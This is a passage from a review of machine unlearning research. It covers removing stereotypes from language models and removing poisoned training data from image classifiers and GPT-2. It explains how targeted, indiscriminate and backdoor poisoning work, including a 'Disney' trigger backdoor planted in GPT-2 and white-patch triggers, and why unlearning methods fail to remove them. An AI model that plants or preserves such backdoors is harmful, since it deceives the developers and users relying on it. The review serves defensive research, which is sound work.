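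Subtracting the task vector removed about half of the bias score's distance from 50, with little damage to the model. The gradient method removed less and did more damage. When asked to continue a sentence about where Sikh communities live, the LLaMA-2 model altered by the gradient method wrote "19 states" and then a string of As and Bs, perhaps because it had trained on answer letters. On the middle-sized OPT model, the gradient method reduced bias more than subtracting the task vector did, but the model's trivia score fell by over a third.

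The gradient results also suggest that the bias is spread across many weights. Changing fewer than 20 per cent of the rows had no effect on the bias score, and changing 40 per cent left all four models unable to answer any trivia question. But a few rows might still have held most of the bias if the ranking failed to find them. The task vector changes all the weights a little, which Dige and colleagues think is one reason it worked better. They also trained the two methods on different data, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

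Subtracting a task vector can also remove a model's ability to describe a prejudice. Given the start of a sentence about what followers of Christian Identity believe, the edited model wrote about Ford pickup trucks, whereas the original model called Christian Identity a racist and anti-Semitic movement.

### BiasUnlearn

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, set out to reach a score of 50 without going past it. Their method, BiasUnlearn, uses a stereotype set, with sentences like "The secretary was the woman", and an anti-stereotype set with the counterparts, such as "The secretary was the man". Both come from StereoSet and cover gender, profession, race and religion. Training minimises

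0.4 × forgetting loss + 0.4 × learning loss + 0.2 × drift

The forgetting loss is negative preference optimisation on the stereotype set, and the learning loss is the ordinary training loss on the anti-stereotype set. Drift is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on unrelated sentences.

The first two terms both favour "the man", so a model that trains for long enough will start to associate secretaries with men. To prevent this, BiasUnlearn mixes a few anti-stereotypes into the set to be forgotten, which slows the shift. It also checks the score for each type of bias on a small development set during training. When a score falls below 50, it swaps the two sets for that type, so that the model trains towards "the woman". In a test that stopped training GPT-2 large after 1,000 steps, the full method gave a stereotype score of 53.7. Without the mixed-in anti-stereotypes,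 the stereotype score was 44.7 and the language score was six points lower.

The table shows scores before and after BiasUnlearn.

| Model | StereoSet, overall | Change in language score | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | CrowS-Pairs, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 62.7 → 50.8 | −0.2 | 59.2 → 52.3 | 62.4 → 50.0 | 72.4 → 48.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 64.3 → 50.6 | −0.3 | 59.2 → 53.0 | 62.2 → 50.0 | 71.4 → 49.5 |
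| Mistral 7B | 65.2 → 49.9 | −1.4 | 63.0 → 51.2 | 54.7 → 47.2 | 69.5 → 51.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7 → 51.7 | −0.4 | 60.3 → 49.6 | 59.1 → 50.3 | 74.3 → 52.4 |

These scores are much better than those of the 2024 methods, though the models were different. Scores close to 50 are partly to be expected, because the swapping steers training by the same measure that the researchers report. The table doesn't show that any single model is neutral on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, because the researchers used a different saved version of each model for each benchmark, as they disclose in an appendix. This weakens the CrowS-Pairs results as independent confirmation, even though the model did not train on those sentences.

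It is also unclear how much the forgetting contributes to BiasUnlearn's results. Ordinary training on anti-stereotypes alone matched its combined score on GPT-2 large (91.1) and Mistral (91.7). This training carried over less well to CrowS-Pairs, where the score for religion was 71.4 on both models.

Unlearning stereotypes seems to have little effect on general ability. Liu and colleagues tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama 3, which have been trained further to work as chatbots. Llama's score on a conversation test fell from 7.83 to 7.68 and Mistral's from 6.60 to 6.49. Scores on six language tasks changed by at most five points, but each task had only 200 examples, so a small loss would be hard to detect.

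### Where the bias is held

BiasUnlearn trains a small set of weights to add to a model's original weights, which it leaves unchanged. Liu and colleagues trained these additional weights on the base models and then added them, unchanged, to the chatbot versions. Llama's stereotype score fell from 66.0 to 50.8 and Mistral's from 65.2 to 53.6. These results were nearly as good as those from training on the chatbots directly. They conclude that base and fine-tuned models share representations of bias, which form during the initial general training and survive later tuning.

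That is plausible, but instruction tuning probably changes most weights only slightly. If so, a correction made for one version should work on the other wherever the bias is stored, so the result is also compatible with a bias spread over the whole network. The researchers also predict that chatbots built on a debiased base model will be essentially unbiased. They did not test this, since they corrected existing chatbots and never fine-tuned a debiased base model.

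Attempts to locate the bias more directly have pointed to different layers. *BiasEdit* (2025), a paper on editing stereotypes out of models, traced gender and race bias in GPT-2 and placed much of it in the lower layers. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) examined three models of eight or nine billion parameters. A simple classifier could best tell stereotyped answers from correct ones in the middle layers, but the influence on the output peaked in the last layer, more than a third of the network's depth later.

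They then broke the models' internal activity into thousands of separate features, picked out those that responded differently to stereotyped answers, and switched them off one at a time. This lowered the measured bias for some features and raised it for others, and no feature had a stable effect across social categories such as age, disability and gender. Developers therefore cannot assume that deleting a stereotype where it is easiest to read will help.

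### Groups and wordings outside the forget set

Dige and colleagues report that subtracting the task vector reduced bias in every CrowS-Pairs category, including some that their training data did not cover, but in their own figures the disability score for the middle-sized OPT model rose from 72.3 to 75.4. The largest improvement outside the categories named in the training data was in LLaMA-2's nationality score, which fell from 59.7 to 50.0. This is less surprising given that StereoSet's "race" sentences, which were in the training data, mostly concern nationalities.

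Correcting one bias can worsen another. Chand and colleagues ran 160 experiments on ten models, with each experiment targeting bias about gender, race, religion or profession. The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6 per cent of experiments, and scores for the other biases got significantly worse in 31.5 per cent of checks. None of the four methods they tested is unlearning in the strict sense. One instructs the model in the prompt to avoid bias, and two adjust its internal activity while it runs. The fourth, BiasEdit, changes the model's weights. It reduced the targeted stereotype the most successfully, but its results also varied the most.

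In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models to prefer unbiased answers to questions about gender, using a method closely related to negative preference optimisation. Average accuracy rose for every other group they tested. But on questions about physical appearance where the right answer was that nobody could tell, accuracy fell significantly in all three models. The average for physical appearance still rose because the models improved so much on questions with a clear answer.

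The evidence that BiasUnlearn generalises is stronger for new tasks than for new groups. When the Llama chatbot continued a piece of text, GPT-4 judged half of its continuations about gender to be biased before unlearning and a quarter afterwards. In longer conversations, the share fell from 68 to 45 per cent, excluding refusals. The training therefore changed more than the model's choice between paired sentences, though 45 per cent is still far from neutral.

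### Neutral scores and fair decisions

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested whether a lower stereotype score leads to fairer decisions. They asked models questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Plain unlearning overshot on Google's Gemma, cutting the average probability of the stereotyped answer from 81 per cent to zero. The researchers added a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two answers' probabilities, which is smallest when the probabilities are equal. With the penalty, the probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 81 to 45 per cent on Gemma and from 78 to 53 per cent on Llama 3.1.

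The researchers then fine-tuned the corrected models to predict income, employment and credit risk. Predictions were fairer than the uncorrected models' in 23 of 27 comparisons between the sexes, and accuracy did not change significantly. But many of the improvements were tiny. In Llama, the correction had shrunk the gap between the stereotyped and the opposite answer from 56 percentage points to 6, but the gap between men and women in predictions of high income fell only from 30.8 points to 30.3. On German credit records, a small dataset, the gap in Llama's predictions more than doubled, from 5.0 to 11.8 points.

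A likely reason is that the income records contain a large difference between men and women, which the model relearns during fine-tuning. Arzaghi and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish a direct relationship between the stereotype score and fair outcomes. They got the fairest results by combining unlearning with a correction to the task's data, adding a copy of each record with the sex switched.

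Recent studies of hiring have found biases that a benchmark of paired sentences can also miss. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs containing subtle social and cultural clues. The amount of bias depended on whether a model compared two candidates directly or scored them all for a shortlist, and asking the model to explain its choice tended to increase it. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found small biases in CV screening, driven mainly by applicants' names. Neither study tested an unlearned model, but a developer who has only balanced "the man" against "the woman" has little reason to expect that these clues no longer affect the model's choices.

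### Removal or suppression

Most of the evidence on whether stereotypes are removed or only suppressed comes from studies of alignment, the training that makes chatbots polite and safe. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites earlier findings that alignment suppresses open stereotyping but leaves the underlying associations intact. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), alignment cut open racial bias in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. But on a test of indirect association, the share of negative words that the model paired with "black" instead of "white" rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent. The aligned model seems to have treated the two words as colours, so its safeguards against racism did not apply. When the test used names that suggest a person's race, the figure was only 38.5 per cent.

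Unlearning changes a model's weights specifically to target a stereotype, so it may remove the stereotype more thoroughly than alignment does. In Arzaghi and colleagues' experiments, some of the benefit survived further training on a new task, which is mild evidence that unlearning does more than suppress stereotypes. Neither Dige and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran the more direct tests, probing and brief retraining, that revealed remaining knowledge in the Harry Potter model.

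Removing stereotypes completely might not be desirable, because a model has to know a stereotype to recognise it in other people's writing. Liu and colleagues report that BiasUnlearn left this ability largely intact. But the Llama chatbot scored about 0.50 on their recognition test before and after unlearning, roughly what guessing would achieve on a two-way choice, so it had little ability to lose.

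## Removing poison when every poisoned example is known

Stereotypes have too many sources to list, but a developer can sometimes list every poisoned example, such as when they all came from one compromised supplier. Retraining from scratch without those examples is then certain to remove the poison, and this is about as easy a case as an unlearning method can face. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) gave eight approximate methods the complete list in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, and none matched retraining across the different kinds of poison.

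They used two models, both tiny by today's standards. One was ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the 50,000 small pictures of CIFAR-10. The other was a 355-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers poisoned 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of the data, or 750 to 1,250 of the pictures. Each method could use up to a tenth of the computation of the original training, or of the fine-tuning for GPT-2. For ResNet-18, that meant 10 passes through the data instead of 100. This is a generous allowance, since a tenth of the cost of training a large modern model is still a lot of money.

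The eight methods included further training on the retain set, gradient ascent, SCRUB and selective synaptic dampening. Noisy training adds random noise to each step of further training. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The remaining two methods change only the last three layers of the network. One trains them further, and the other retrains them from random weights.

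### Four kinds of poison

A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one particular input. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a certain photograph of a frog as "truck". The attacker takes 750 pictures of trucks, leaves their labels alone, and alters their pixels slightly. The attacker calculates these changes so that the gradient from training on the trucks points in nearly the same direction as the gradient from training on the frog with the label "truck". The developer sees only correctly labelled trucks, but each training step on them also teaches the model to classify the frog as a truck.

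The backdoor attack used the film reviews, with "Disney" as the trigger word. The word occurred in 355 of the 25,000 training reviews, and the researchers changed the labels of those reviews.

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. The attacker first finds a set of weights that performs badly, then designs poisoned pictures whose gradients cancel out those of the clean data at those weights. Training can then settle there, because no gradient is left to move the weights. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how much this attack could alter a picture, and they concede that it may not be realistic.

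Gaussian poisoning, introduced as a test of unlearning, adds random noise to some of the training inputs. It does no noticeable harm to the model.

### Random noise as an audit

The tester keeps a record of the noise added to each picture. During training, the model adapts slightly to the noisy versions, which affects how its loss responds to small changes in the input. To look for this trace, the tester takes the clean version of a picture, calculates the gradient g of the loss with respect to its pixels, and compares it with the recorded noise ξ:

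score = (g · ξ) / (σ × length of g)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and g · ξ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists of numbers. If the model never trained on the noise, g and ξ are unrelated, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noise moves the mean away from 0.

For a picture with three pixels, noise of (2, −1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4, 0) and σ = 1, the score is (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4, where 5 is the length of the gradient. A single score of this size tells us little, because chance often produces it. But the average over 750 unrelated pictures would rarely be more than 0.07 away from zero. In one experiment, Pawelczyk and colleagues found an average 0.35 away from zero in the poisoned classifier and 0.23 away after noisy training, so about two-thirds of the trace remained.

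The audit can also work as a form of membership inference. The tester sets a threshold that only 1 per cent of fresh, unused noise would pass, then measures what share of the noise used in the poisoning passes it. That share was 2.8 per cent for the poisoned classifier and would be 1 per cent after perfect unlearning.

The standard membership test, which flags examples with an unusually low loss, missed these failures. At the same false-alarm rate, it did little better than chance even on the model before unlearning. Most of the eight methods therefore passed it, but this was very weak evidence that they had worked. Stronger membership tests exist, but they usually require training hundreds of extra models, whereas the Gaussian test needs only one.

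To run the audit, the tester has to add the noise before training and have access to the model's gradients afterwards. The audit is therefore better suited to checking an unlearning method in advance than to checking whether a company has removed photos it took years ago. A remaining trace of harmless noise is evidence that the listed examples still influence the weights. This is not a security problem in itself, and it matters most when the complaint is about privacy or consent.

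### Results with the complete list

The table gives the image classifier's results with 750 poisoned pictures. The "trace" column is the percentage of the Gaussian noise that passes the threshold.

| Method | Accuracy, indiscriminate poison (%) | Accuracy, Gaussian poison (%) | Trace, Gaussian poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.67 | – | 2.8 |
| Retraining from scratch | 89.24 | 89.9 | 1.0 |
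| Further training on clean data | 87.71 | 90.2 | 2.8 |
| Noisy training | 10 | 87.3 | 1.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 62.1 | 1.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 10 | 85.0 | 2.4 |
| Further training, last layers | 71.20 | 90.2 | 2.7 |
| Retraining, last layers | 49.90 | 88.8 | 2.6 |
| SCRUB | 85.48 | – | – |

Further training on clean data, the simplest method, worked best against indiscriminate poison, recovering about 80 per cent of the lost accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned pictures it recovered an even larger share, raising accuracy from 69.62 to 86.69 per cent. For a developer who only wants a working classifier, that is a decent repair for a tenth of the computation needed for retraining. More training would probably not have recovered the rest quickly, since with 750 poisoned pictures the last two of the ten passes added only 0.4 percentage points.

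But the same method left the Gaussian trace untouched, and it usually failed against targeted poison too. After Gaussian poisoning, the model it produced was as accurate as the retrained model, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the model was fully repaired.

Gradient ascent removed some of the Gaussian and targeted poison from the image classifier, but it lowered accuracy by far more than ten percentage points. When it was used against indiscriminate poison, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. Changing only the last layers made the indiscriminate attack worse, perhaps because the earlier layers were damaged too. SCRUB recovered about half of the lost accuracy, although in their discussion Pawelczyk and colleagues count this as a complete failure.

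A method's success on one model also did not reliably predict its success on the other. Noisy training was the best method against Gaussian poison in the image classifier. But on GPT-2, with 2.5 per cent of the reviews poisoned, it removed most of the trace and left accuracy at 81.4 per cent, compared with 88.5 per cent after retraining. None of the methods tested on GPT-2 removed the "Disney" backdoor.

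The evidence on targeted poison is more limited than the rest. The attack failed on 71.2 per cent of the pictures that the researchers tried to get misclassified, and those pictures can't be used to test unlearning because there was nothing to unlearn. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that current methods offer "limited benefit over retraining". That seems right for models of this size, which are cheap to retrain. For a model that costs millions to train, a developer might accept an 80 per cent repair, provided the poison was of a kind that further training can repair.

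### Two explanations

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The first is that poison moves the weights much farther than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. They tested this on logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single best set of weights, using features from a trained ResNet-18. Removing up to 384 poisoned examples shifted the best weights much more than removing the same number of clean ones. This held for both targeted and indiscriminate poison.

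The other explanation concerns the direction of the shift. Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every clean example. The poisoned examples have x₂ = 1, and training on them has raised w₂ from 0 to 5. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for w₂ is

(prediction − correct answer) × x₂

which is zero for every clean example. Training on clean data can continue forever without changing w₂, and any input with x₂ = 1 still gets an extra 5 points. The poison has shifted the weights at right angles to every direction in which clean data can move them.

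Real data usually varies at least a little in every direction, so the correction is more likely to be very slow than impossible. Pawelczyk and colleagues built an artificial dataset of this kind, with 10,000 examples and 1,000 features. The first 50 features had a variance of 1 and the other 950 a variance of 0.0001. Under plain gradient descent, an error in the weight of a low-variance feature shrinks roughly 10,000 times more slowly than one in the weight of a high-variance feature, so with limited compute it barely changes.

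They added 1,000 poisoned examples to this dataset and found that the clean-data gradients were almost at right angles to the direction of the repair. When they instead removed 3,200 clean examples, a number chosen so that the weights had to move equally far, the gradients pointed partly in the direction of the repair. This suggests that distance alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

It is unclear how far this carries over to deep networks. The general idea is plausible, since clean pictures rarely contain a trigger or a pattern of carefully designed noise. But a linear model has fixed features, whereas further training of a deep network also changes its features, and so may disturb the poison indirectly. The experiment on direction also used indiscriminate poison, whose damage further training on clean data largely repaired in ResNet-18. If the shift there had been at right angles to everything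 clean data can correct, accuracy should hardly have recovered.

The second explanation also doesn't cover every method that failed. Pawelczyk and colleagues infer from it that a full repair has to use gradients from the poisoned examples. Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB all use them and still failed, possibly because it is hard to tell when to stop. In the small example, lowering w₂ from 5 to −20 moves it in the right direction, but so far that it ruins the model's answers on any input with x₂ = 1.

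### Flipped labels and visible triggers

Unlearning has done better against cruder poison. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, corrected wrong labels instead of deleting the examples. They swapped labels between pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, such as "cat" and "truck", which cut the accuracy of a network with 1.8 million parameters by about ten percentage points from its normal 87 per cent. Their simplest update is

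new θ = θ − τ × (gradient with correct labels − gradient with wrong labels)

where τ is a small step size. A second version multiplies the difference by the inverse curvature, as influence functions do. Both versions changed only the last, fully connected layers.

With 2,500 flipped labels, both updates brought the model close to its original accuracy, as did ordinary further training. The simple update took about 10 seconds and the other 20.8, while retraining took more than 15 minutes. No method removed the effect completely, and the results got steadily worse as the number of flipped labels rose. With 10,000 flipped labels, a fifth of the dataset, none of the quick methods repaired the model sufficiently. SISA was unaffected by the number of flipped labels because it retrained every shard, but it gave the lowest accuracy and saved no time.

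The explanation about right angles may account for the good results at 2,500. A picture of a cat labelled "truck" is still an ordinary picture of a cat, so training on thousands of correctly labelled cats moves the weights back in the relevant directions. However, the correction requires knowing the right label for each poisoned example, not just which examples are poisoned.

Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *MUBox*, covering 23 methods, including full retraining and SISA. They also used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and assumed that the developer knew every poisoned example. For their backdoor test, they added a four-by-four-pixel patch to the bottom right corner of 5,000 training pictures, a tenth of the dataset, and relabelled them all as one class.

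Most methods neutralised this backdoor while keeping accuracy high. Four of the five exceptions came from a 2023 unlearning competition. One of these kept its normal accuracy but still gave the attacker's answer for 35 per cent of pictures with the patch. The fifth exception, L-CODEC, made the network put everything in the attacker's class. The retrained model also gave the attacker's answer about 10 per cent of the time, because a tenth of the test pictures belonged to that class.

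These results look much more encouraging than those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, probably mainly because the attacks differ. A bright patch with a changed label is the same in every poisoned picture, so the forget set gives a method a strong and consistent signal. The targeted attack spreads its effect over subtle changes that differ from picture to picture, and it leaves the labels correct. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a similar reason for their poor results with selective synaptic dampening, which had removed triggers in earlier studies. Li and colleagues also measured only how often the attacker's answer appeared and the model's accuracy on clean pictures. They did not report how often pictures with the patch got their correct labels back, so their figures show that the attack stopped working but provide little evidence about healing.

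When labels had been flipped, several methods restored the accuracy of the affected classes but still reproduced the wrong labels on the poisoned examples. The ranking of methods also changed with the number of flipped labels. ℓ1-sparsity, which penalises large weights during further training, still reproduced most of the wrong labels when 2,500 were flipped, but gave the best balance between accuracy and removal when 5,000 were. A developer therefore could not use the results of one test to choose a method for the other.

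### Removing what the clean data does not need

If clean data cannot correct certain directions in the weights, a method could find those directions and remove whatever is there. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) presents such a method, MinNorm-OG (OG stands for orthogonal gradient).

A large network can fit its whole training set exactly, poison included, which is a problem for all unlearning methods based on loss gradients. The loss on each example is then at its minimum, so the gradient is zero for clean and poisoned examples alike. Further training, gradient ascent and influence functions all work by scaling and combining these gradients, so a step from such a model changes nothing apart from any random noise that the method adds. Real classifiers seldom fit their data exactly, so their gradients are small rather than zero.

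An exact fit also makes "a model that fits the clean data" a useless target, because the poisoned model already does. Block and colleagues instead aim for the simplest model that fits the clean data, with simplicity usually measured by the size of the weights. Their method uses the gradient of the model's output, which is generally not zero even when the loss gradient is. It looks for a change Δ to the weights that minimises

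‖θ + Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

where Δ must be at right angles to the output gradients on a sample of clean examples. The first term makes the weights smaller, and the second, with a strength λ, prevents large jumps. The condition on Δ means that, to a first approximation, the model's answers on those clean examples stay the same. The method alternates such steps with ordinary training on clean data, to correct the errors of the approximation.

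In the example with two weights, the output gradient for a clean example is (x₁, 0), so a change at right angles to it can alter only w₂. With λ = 0, the method reduces w₂ from 5 to 0, which no amount of training on clean examples could do. With λ = 1, it reduces w₂ to 2.5. The method never trains on the poisoned examples and needs the list of poisoned examples only to keep them out of the clean sample.

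In their poisoning test, Block and colleagues trained a small network to follow a sine curve, with some poisoned points at a height of 1.5. They measured the largest distance between the network's output and the true curve. After 100 passes, the median was 1.07 with MinNorm-OG, 1.85 with further training, 1.81 with NegGrad+ and 27.7 with gradient ascent. Further training with a penalty on large weights came closest to MinNorm-OG among the conventional methods, at 1.67. After 1,000 passes, the median was 0.84 with MinNorm-OG and 1.29 with the penalty method.

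That is a clear lead, but a sine curve only runs between −1 and 1, so an error of 0.84 somewhere along it is still large. The mathematical guarantees cover only linear models, linear networks and two-layer networks. In a different task on CIFAR-10, making a classifier forget colours, no method preserved accuracy well. The researchers did not test MinNorm-OG on the attacks that had defeated the other methods. Shrinking whatever a sample of clean data doesn't use is also risky, because some of it may be useful for inputs missing from the sample.

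### Slightly altered examples

Even a method that gives the right results on the listed examples may leave something behind in their neighbourhood. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, call this residual knowledge. They add a little random noise to a forgotten picture many times over and compute

residual knowledge = (share that the unlearned model gets right) / (share that a retrained model gets right)

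If the unlearned model recognises 80 of 100 noisy copies of the picture and the retrained model recognises 64, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio above 1 suggests that having trained on the picture still helps the unlearned model recognise it.

Hsu and colleagues tested the same eight methods as Pawelczyk and colleagues on ResNet-18, using each to make the model forget half the pictures in one class of CIFAR-10. When the pictures were changed very slightly, by about 0.03, more than 7 per cent of the forgotten pictures showed residual knowledge. Further training on clean data, whether of the whole network or only its last layers, left about as much residual knowledge as in the original model. With gradient ascent and selective synaptic dampening, the residual knowledge score was below 1 even without noise, which means the models had forgotten too much. Their accuracy on new pictures was 86.0 and 88.6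 per cent, compared with 93.3 per cent for the retrained model. In a larger test with a hundred classes of ImageNet pictures, further training again left residual knowledge.

The researchers also prove that an unlearned model and a retrained one must disagree near some inputs, even when the unlearning satisfies the usual ε and δ guarantee. The proof treats inputs as points on a high-dimensional sphere and assumes that the two models agree on at most half of it. This assumption is odd for models that are supposed to be nearly alike, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

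These forget sets were ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, and a model that still recognises a slightly blurred aeroplane harms nobody unless the picture's owner wanted it forgotten. With poison, the corresponding danger would be that a repaired model ignores the original trigger but still responds to a fainter or slightly shifted one. Hsu and colleagues did not test this. A developer who has removed a backdoor could check for this problem with fairly little effort by trying many variations of the trigger.

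Their remedy, RURK, trains the model on the retain set while raising its loss on altered copies of the forgotten pictures. On CIFAR-10 it kept accuracy at 92.6 per cent and came slightly closer to the retrained model on the usual measures than NegGrad+, the next best method. But the developer has no retrained model to compare with, so they can use RURK to reduce residual knowledge but can't tell when to stop. RURK misclassified 14.6 per cent of the forgotten pictures, compared with 9.5 per cent for the retrained model.

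## Removing poison when only part of it has been found

Developers rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples. A company that checks a random tenth of a large web dataset by hand will find about a tenth of the poison, and checking the rest may be far too expensive. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "corrective unlearning" for repairing a model when the developer has found only some of the bad data and may not know how the attacker altered it. In the paper's benchmark, which used image classifiers, retraining from scratch, the usual standard of comparison, often failed.

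### Why retraining stops being the standard

Suppose that an attacker has poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 and the developer finds 400, or 80 per cent, of them. The retain set then contains 49,500 clean pictures and 100 poisoned ones, and a model retrained on it still has the backdoor. Poisoning only 100 pictures in total, 0.2 per cent of the data, was enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on CIFAR-10.

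The clean pictures don't correct this, because none of them contains the trigger. The proper target is a model trained without any of the poison, found or not. Researchers can train one for comparison because they planted the poison themselves, but a developer who has found only part of the poison can't.

Developers could also use the poison they have found to search for the rest, and retrain once they have removed it all. Goel and colleagues expect this to be difficult in realistic cases. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, attackers try to make their changes hard to notice, and a few hundred examples may not be enough to learn what to look for. This is a general argument from learning theory, but some triggers, such as a white patch always in the same corner, would probably be easy to find.

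### Two faults and two measures

One of the two faults the benchmark tests is a backdoor. To create it, the researchers took 1 per cent of the training pictures, turned 0.3 per cent of each picture's pixels (about three) white in the bottom right corner, and changed its label to the first class in the list.

For the other fault, they took two similar classes and gave half the pictures in each the other's label. The classes were cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and maples and oaks in CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes. The swaps affected 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent of CIFAR-100. An attacker could cause such errors, but so could annotators who misunderstood their instructions.

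The forget set was a random sample of 10 to 100 per cent of the bad pictures. The poison found in practice may be less representative. A developer who traces some poison to one hacked website learns little about what the attacker put on other sites. The benchmark also leaves out cases where the developer puts clean pictures in the forget set by mistake.

Goel and colleagues measured corrected accuracy, the share of new pictures of the affected kind that the repaired model classifies correctly. For the backdoor, these are pictures with the white patch, and for the swapped labels, they are cats and dogs, or maples and oaks. Goel and colleagues also measured utility, the model's accuracy on all other new pictures. The best method comes close to the fully clean model at the lowest discovery rate.

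### What each method achieved

The table summarises the results on the two CIFAR datasets. The change in utility is the average over all discovery rates for the backdoor on CIFAR-10, where accuracy started at 90.5 per cent. The "bad teacher" method trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set and the original model on the retain set.

| Method | Backdoor | Swapped labels | Change in utility (points) | Time (minutes) |
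|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | No improvement below 80% found | Improves steadily as more is found | +0.8 | 49.9 |
| Further training on the retain set | Poor | Better than SCRUB | +1.0 | 10.5 |
| SCRUB | Poor, but better than further training | Worse than further training | +0.7 | 16.9 |
| Bad teacher | Poor | Poor | +0.3 | 33.2 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | Works with 10% found | No improvement | −8.9 | 1.8 |

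Retraining probably does better on swapped labels because removing some of the wrong labels leaves the right ones in the majority. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of cats, and after the swap 2,500 are labelled "cat" and 2,500 "dog". If the developer finds and removes half of the wrongly labelled ones, 2,500 right labels remain against 1,250 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the remaining cat pictures have the right label. Each further removal raises that share. Right labels don't offset the backdoor in this way, because all the remaining pictures with a white patch train the model to give the same wrong answer.

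Swapped labels can also do damage that a test on new pictures misses. With the smallest number of swaps, the models classified new cats and dogs about as well as before but gave wrong answers on the mislabelled pictures they had trained on. Goel and colleagues therefore recommend testing a repaired model on both new pictures and the mislabelled ones.

A repeat of the backdoor test used PCam, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes, which the classifier has to check for cancer that has spread. Retraining, further training and the bad teacher again failed until the developer had found most of the poison, and dampening again worked at low discovery rates. This time SCRUB also did well. It pushes the model away from its original answers on the forget set, and PCam has only two possible answers. If the patch makes the classifier call a diseased sample healthy, moving away from "healthy" leads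 to the right diagnosis. In CIFAR-10, moving away from the attacker's class leaves nine possible answers, eight of which are wrong.

### Selective synaptic dampening

Selective synaptic dampening edits the weights directly, with no further training. It estimates how important each weight is to a set of examples by how sensitive the loss on them is to that weight, using the average squared gradient. Call this F for the forget set and R for the retain set. The method then applies a rule to every weight:

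if F > α × R, new weight = weight × min(λ × R / F, 1)

otherwise, the weight stays as it is

The method shrinks a weight only if its importance to the forget set exceeds its importance to the rest of the data by a margin set by α, and λ controls how much the weight shrinks.

Suppose a weight of 0.4 is 800 times as important to the forget set as to the retain set, α is 10 and λ is 1. The ratio of 800 exceeds α, so the method multiplies the weight by 1/800, which leaves 0.0005. With λ = 10, it would multiply the weight by 1/80, which leaves 0.005. A weight with a ratio of 5 would not change.

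Undiscovered poison in the retain set lowers the ratio, but usually not enough for the method to miss the weight. Suppose a weight has an importance of 100 on poisoned pictures and 0.1 on clean ones, for a true ratio of 1,000. If the developer has found 50 of 500 poisoned pictures, the other 450 make up about 0.9 per cent of the retain set and raise its average importance from 0.1 to about 1. The ratio falls to 100, still far above a threshold of 10. And because the method never trains on the retain set, the undiscovered poison cannot restore the backdoor.

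Removing the backdoor lowered accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 90.5 to about 81.6 per cent, and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, where the network was larger. The results also depended heavily on the settings. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings at each discovery rate and kept the best. Among the combinations that preserved the most accuracy, only a few removed much of the backdoor.

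### What the importance ratios show

Goel and colleagues suspected that a few weights connect the white patch with the wrong class, while the confusion between cats and dogs is spread across many weights. They tested this by comparing the ratio F/R for every weight under each fault. A few weights had extreme ratios with the backdoor, as high as 800, while none reached 200 with the swapped labels. They regard this as confirming their hypothesis.

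The evidence is fairly strong in the backdoor case. The extreme weights exist, and shrinking weights chosen by this ratio removes the backdoor. The result also agrees with an older backdoor defence, which prunes a small set of weights.

The evidence that the effect of the swapped labels is spread across many weights is weaker, because a low ratio can have another cause. A mislabelled cat looks like any other cat, so the weights that matter for it also matter for the correctly labelled cats and dogs in the retain set. The ratio would then be low even if a handful of shared weights caused all the confusion. A low ratio shows that few weights matter only for the swapped labels, which is enough to explain why dampening fails, but it does not show how many weights are involved. A ratio approaching 200 is also not small in itself. It is higher than several of the thresholds that the researchers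 tried, so dampening did shrink some weights at those thresholds, but this did not help.

A more direct test would replace small groups of weights with those of a clean model that started from the same random values, and count how many replacements it takes to end the confusion.

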